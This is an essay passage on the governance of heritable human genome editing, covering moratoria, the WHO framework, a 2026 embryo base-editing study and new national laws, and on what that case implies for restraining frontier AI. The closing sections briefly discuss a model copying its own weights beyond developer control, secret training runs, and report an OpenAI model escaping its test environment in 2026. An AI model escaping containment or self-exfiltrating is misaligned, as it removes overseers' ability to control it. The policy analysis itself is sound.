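In March 2019 Eric Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project, and 17 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. The signatories included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of CRISPR, as well as Berg and Baylis. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that they supported laboratory research and somatic treatments. Under their proposal, each government would pledge to allow no clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a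 particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally for about two years, judged the use justified and found broad agreement among its own people. The signatories preferred voluntary pledges to a treaty, which they thought would be too rigid.

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had taken a different position. They condemned the experiment but wrote that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. In 2020 a commission of the American academies and the Royal Society described such a pathway, limited at first to severe single-gene diseases in couples with few or no other ways to have a healthy child of their own. Both camps would have forbidden an edited pregnancy that year, but they disagreed about what should happen once the technique was safe.

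A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe disagreed with both. Its report, *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023), proposed keeping the ban even if the technology became safe and effective.

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee within weeks of the scandal, and the committee published a governance framework in July 2021. It recommended a registry of clinical trials, a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe work, and international cooperation to stop researchers and patients from moving to countries with weak rules. Such a channel would have been useful to the Americans who knew about the experiment in 2018. The WHO can't make any government adopt these measures. Jamie Metzl, who served on the committee, wrote in 2026 that "far too little has happened" since. Metzl opposes both a permanent ban and unrestricted editing.

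Sheila Jasanoff and Ben Hurlbut, who also criticized Asilomar, object to leaving such decisions to scientific academies at all. With the bioengineer Krishanu Saha, they argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the academies were treating a question about what kind of future people want as a question about managing risk. In their view, experts decide which issues are urgent and consult the public about a technology they already assume will arrive. Jasanoff and Hurlbut later proposed a "global observatory" to collect views from many cultures and check whether official discussions were leaving out important questions.

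The summit statements are good evidence for their complaint. In 2015 the organisers made broad societal consensus a condition of clinical use. Three years later, with no sign of a consensus, the organisers of the next summit decided it was time to plan a route to trials. Stefan Schennach, the Austrian politician who wrote the European report, objected that the question had shifted from "whether" to "how". The academies did accept some of this criticism. At a third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers said heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" and that public debate mattered for deciding whether anyone should ever use it.

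Jasanoff and her colleagues are less convincing on what would count as an answer. An observatory can collect opinions from a hundred countries, but somebody still has to decide when those opinions amount to consent. National parliaments have made more of these decisions than either side tends to acknowledge. Britain, Germany and the countries that joined the Oviedo Convention early all had binding rules before CRISPR existed.

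### The restraint in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on human germline editing. Their members develop somatic treatments, such as the one for sickle-cell disease first approved in 2023. Another scandal over edited babies could reduce public support for all of these treatments and lead to new rules on them, so the companies have a commercial reason to defend the ban.

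Other companies would like to end the restraint. Manhattan Genomics, an American start-up that first called itself the Manhattan Project, announced in 2025 that it wanted to correct disease genes in embryos. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million for similar research. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was among its backers and that the company had looked at countries where it might be able to work. Preventive said it would not start a pregnancy until research had shown the method was safe.

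The most important experiment came from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried base editing, which nicks one strand of DNA and changes a single letter, whereas ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands. They injected an editor into human eggs and one-cell embryos, with no pregnancy planned. They targeted a gene that affects cholesterol and a pair of genes that affect haemoglobin, because researchers had already studied these genes in somatic editing.

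Of the 77 cells from 13 embryos that received the editor as a protein, 61% had the intended change in both copies of the cholesterol gene, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither. The team found no large deletions at the target in 124 samples. With ordinary CRISPR, more than a third of attempts to read the target sites failed, which suggests that the embryos had lost or badly damaged the DNA there.

The errors depended heavily on the guide, the piece of RNA that leads the editor to its target. The guide for the cholesterol gene caused edits at one unintended site, in fewer than 1% of readings. The guide for the haemoglobin genes caused edits at 11 of the 14 suspect sites the team checked, with edits in about 37% of readings at the worst site. The form of the editor also affected the embryos' development. When the team injected it as RNA instead of protein, none of 19 embryos developed beyond the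 first few cell divisions.

Mosaicism is the harder problem. In seven of nine embryos tested, different cells carried different versions of the cholesterol gene. A clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. If a tenth of the cells have the wrong version and the clinic tests five, the chance that all five look right is

0.9^5 ≈ 59%.

The cells it tests also come from the part of the embryo that forms the placenta, so they may not match the future child.

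The team posted these results as a preprint in June, under a title describing editing "without chromosomal alterations". *Nature* published the final version on 9 September under a different title, listed in AZoLifeSciences' *Human Embryos Repair Single-Strand DNA Damage Reliably but Fail at Double-Strand Breaks* (2026). By then the team was reporting some large deletions, though far fewer than with ordinary CRISPR. Egli said that "it is currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Metzl had read the preprint as a sign that some of the main technical obstacles were becoming manageable. That still seems right about the trend, but the obstacles are bigger than they looked in June.

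The American limit on federal funding did not prevent the experiment. The technology-transfer office of a Czech research institute paid for the first two years, and a related foundation then took over, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026). Some of the co-authors work for Genomic Prediction, a company that screens embryos for fertility patients.

Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag" (Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). She also suggested that the Columbia team might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). It is hard to see which agreement she meant, since American scientists had been editing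 embryos in the laboratory for years and the summit organisers had never opposed it. Her worry about where the work leads is more persuasive, because each laboratory success makes the forbidden step easier, even if nobody involved wants to take it.

On 17 July 2026, Japan made it a crime to implant a gene-edited embryo in a person or an animal. The penalty is up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Scientists may still edit embryos for basic research, but they must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days, and the government can order changes or a halt. Japan had previously relied on guidelines, and an expert panel concluded that "legal regulation is necessary" to make them effective (Science Japan).

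South Africa is still deciding whether to allow heritable genome editing. Its research ethics council included a section on the subject in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups asked for wider consultation. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). Donrich Thaldar, a law professor, argued at the meeting that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should cover heritable editing, which would oblige the state to justify any restriction. If a court accepted such an argument, the restraint could weaken without any scientist breaking the rules.

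### The case as an argument about AI

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 listed human cloning and germline modification among the technologies that society had already paused. Katja Grace made the argument more fully in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, though her study of Asilomar was much more cautious. She described human genetic modification as an economically valuable technology that countries had barely pursued, even though it could make them more competitive and they had not explicitly coordinated. This seriously challenges the idea that no country will hold back from a useful technology unless a treaty binds its rivals.

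In October 2025 the institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The organisers of the 2015 summit set nearly the same two conditions for germline editing. In both cases it is difficult to settle who decides when the conditions have been met.

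"Valuable" is the weak word in the argument. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. If both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of having the disease, so the chance that all of five embryos have it is

0.25^5 ≈ 0.1%.

Germline editing helps mainly in the very rare cases where all of a couple's embryos would inherit a disease. Jerabek and colleagues add that it might help some couples who end up with too few healthy embryos, since many embryo transfers fail. Larger benefits, such as a lower risk of heart disease or higher intelligence, would involve many genes, and researchers don't yet know which combinations to change. The restraint so far has therefore mostly meant forgoing edits that scientists could not yet do well.

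The benefits would also come slowly. A government that wanted cleverer engineers or stronger soldiers would wait about twenty years to find out whether the edits had worked, and by then it would probably have lost power. No army expects to lose a war because a rival has edited embryos. This delay probably explains more of the restraint on germline editing than all the summit statements. AI companies, by contrast, can sell a new model within weeks of finishing it, and armed forces already use AI to choose targets. A country that stopped developing frontier AI would notice the losses before its next election.

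Grace's observation still has some force, because states often race for technologies whose benefits they overestimate. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, both spent money on psychic spying. Their failure to race for enhanced humans suggests that disapproval helped restrain them. But it is weak evidence about whether disapproval would restrain states from pursuing a technology with obvious advantages.

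A law to restrain frontier AI is easier to write than one to restrain germline editing because it has to cover fewer actors. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and governments know where they are. Many fertility clinics could carry out an edited pregnancy with help from a competent molecular biologist, so restraint in germline editing depends on thousands of people choosing not to do it. However, hardly any fertility doctors want to edit embryos, while the AI companies all want to continue training frontier models, so the companies may be harder to restrain even though there are fewer of them.

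A breach would be hard to detect in both germline editing and AI. An edited child carries the evidence for life, but someone has to test for it. A secret training run needs a large data center while it is running, but leaves almost no evidence afterwards. An AI company would also have less reason to reveal a breach than He Jiankui did, because it can profit from a secret model by using it for its own research, whereas he had nothing to gain from a success that nobody heard about.

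Many people also feel that germline editing is wrong in itself. The European parliamentarians described it as crossing "a line viewed as ethically inviolable". People object mainly to enhancement. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, a median of 70% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 14% thought it appropriate to make the baby more intelligent. Few people feel this way about training an AI model, and many use one every day. Some recoil from the idea of a machine that could replace humanity, which may be why campaigners now target superintelligence instead of AI in general.

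Many of the bans were also easier to introduce because they came into force before anyone could edit an embryo, when there was no industry or customer base to oppose them. It is too late for legislators to restrict today's AI at that stage, but they might still be able to do so for systems that no one has built.

### Whether AI has a germline

The line between somatic and germline editing leaves the most useful medicine on the permitted side, so patients and companies have little reason to attack it. The line depends on a physical act, placing an embryo in a womb, that a court can establish after the fact. Better editing tools don't change that act, which is the same in 2026 as it was in 1997.

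Compute thresholds lack this last quality, since better algorithms keep moving dangerous models below any fixed number. A line between narrow and general AI would more closely resemble the germline restraint. Governments could allow systems that fold proteins or read X-rays and forbid general ones that outperform people at everything. But general models already do much of the useful work, so this ban would sacrifice much of AI's value. A ban on AI that improves itself without human direction would sacrifice less today, but companies hand research over to their models gradually, so no single act corresponds to the embryo transfer.

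Some narrower acts are more like germline editing. One is letting an AI system order the launch of nuclear weapons, a decision that Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 should stay with humans. Another could be deliberately giving a model the means to copy its own weights to computers outside its developer's control. A legislature can describe these acts in a sentence, hardly anyone loses money by giving them up, and most people find them alarming without being persuaded. The germline case supports bans on such acts much better than it supports a general halt in frontier AI, the purpose for which it was cited in the 2023 letter.

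Even if such acts were clearly prohibited, an AI developer could violate the prohibition without choosing to, a problem that biologists never had. An edited embryo stays in its dish until a doctor decides to move it, so a law only has to deter the doctor. The OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in 2026 did so without anyone telling it to. A criminal penalty might still persuade the developer to contain its models better.
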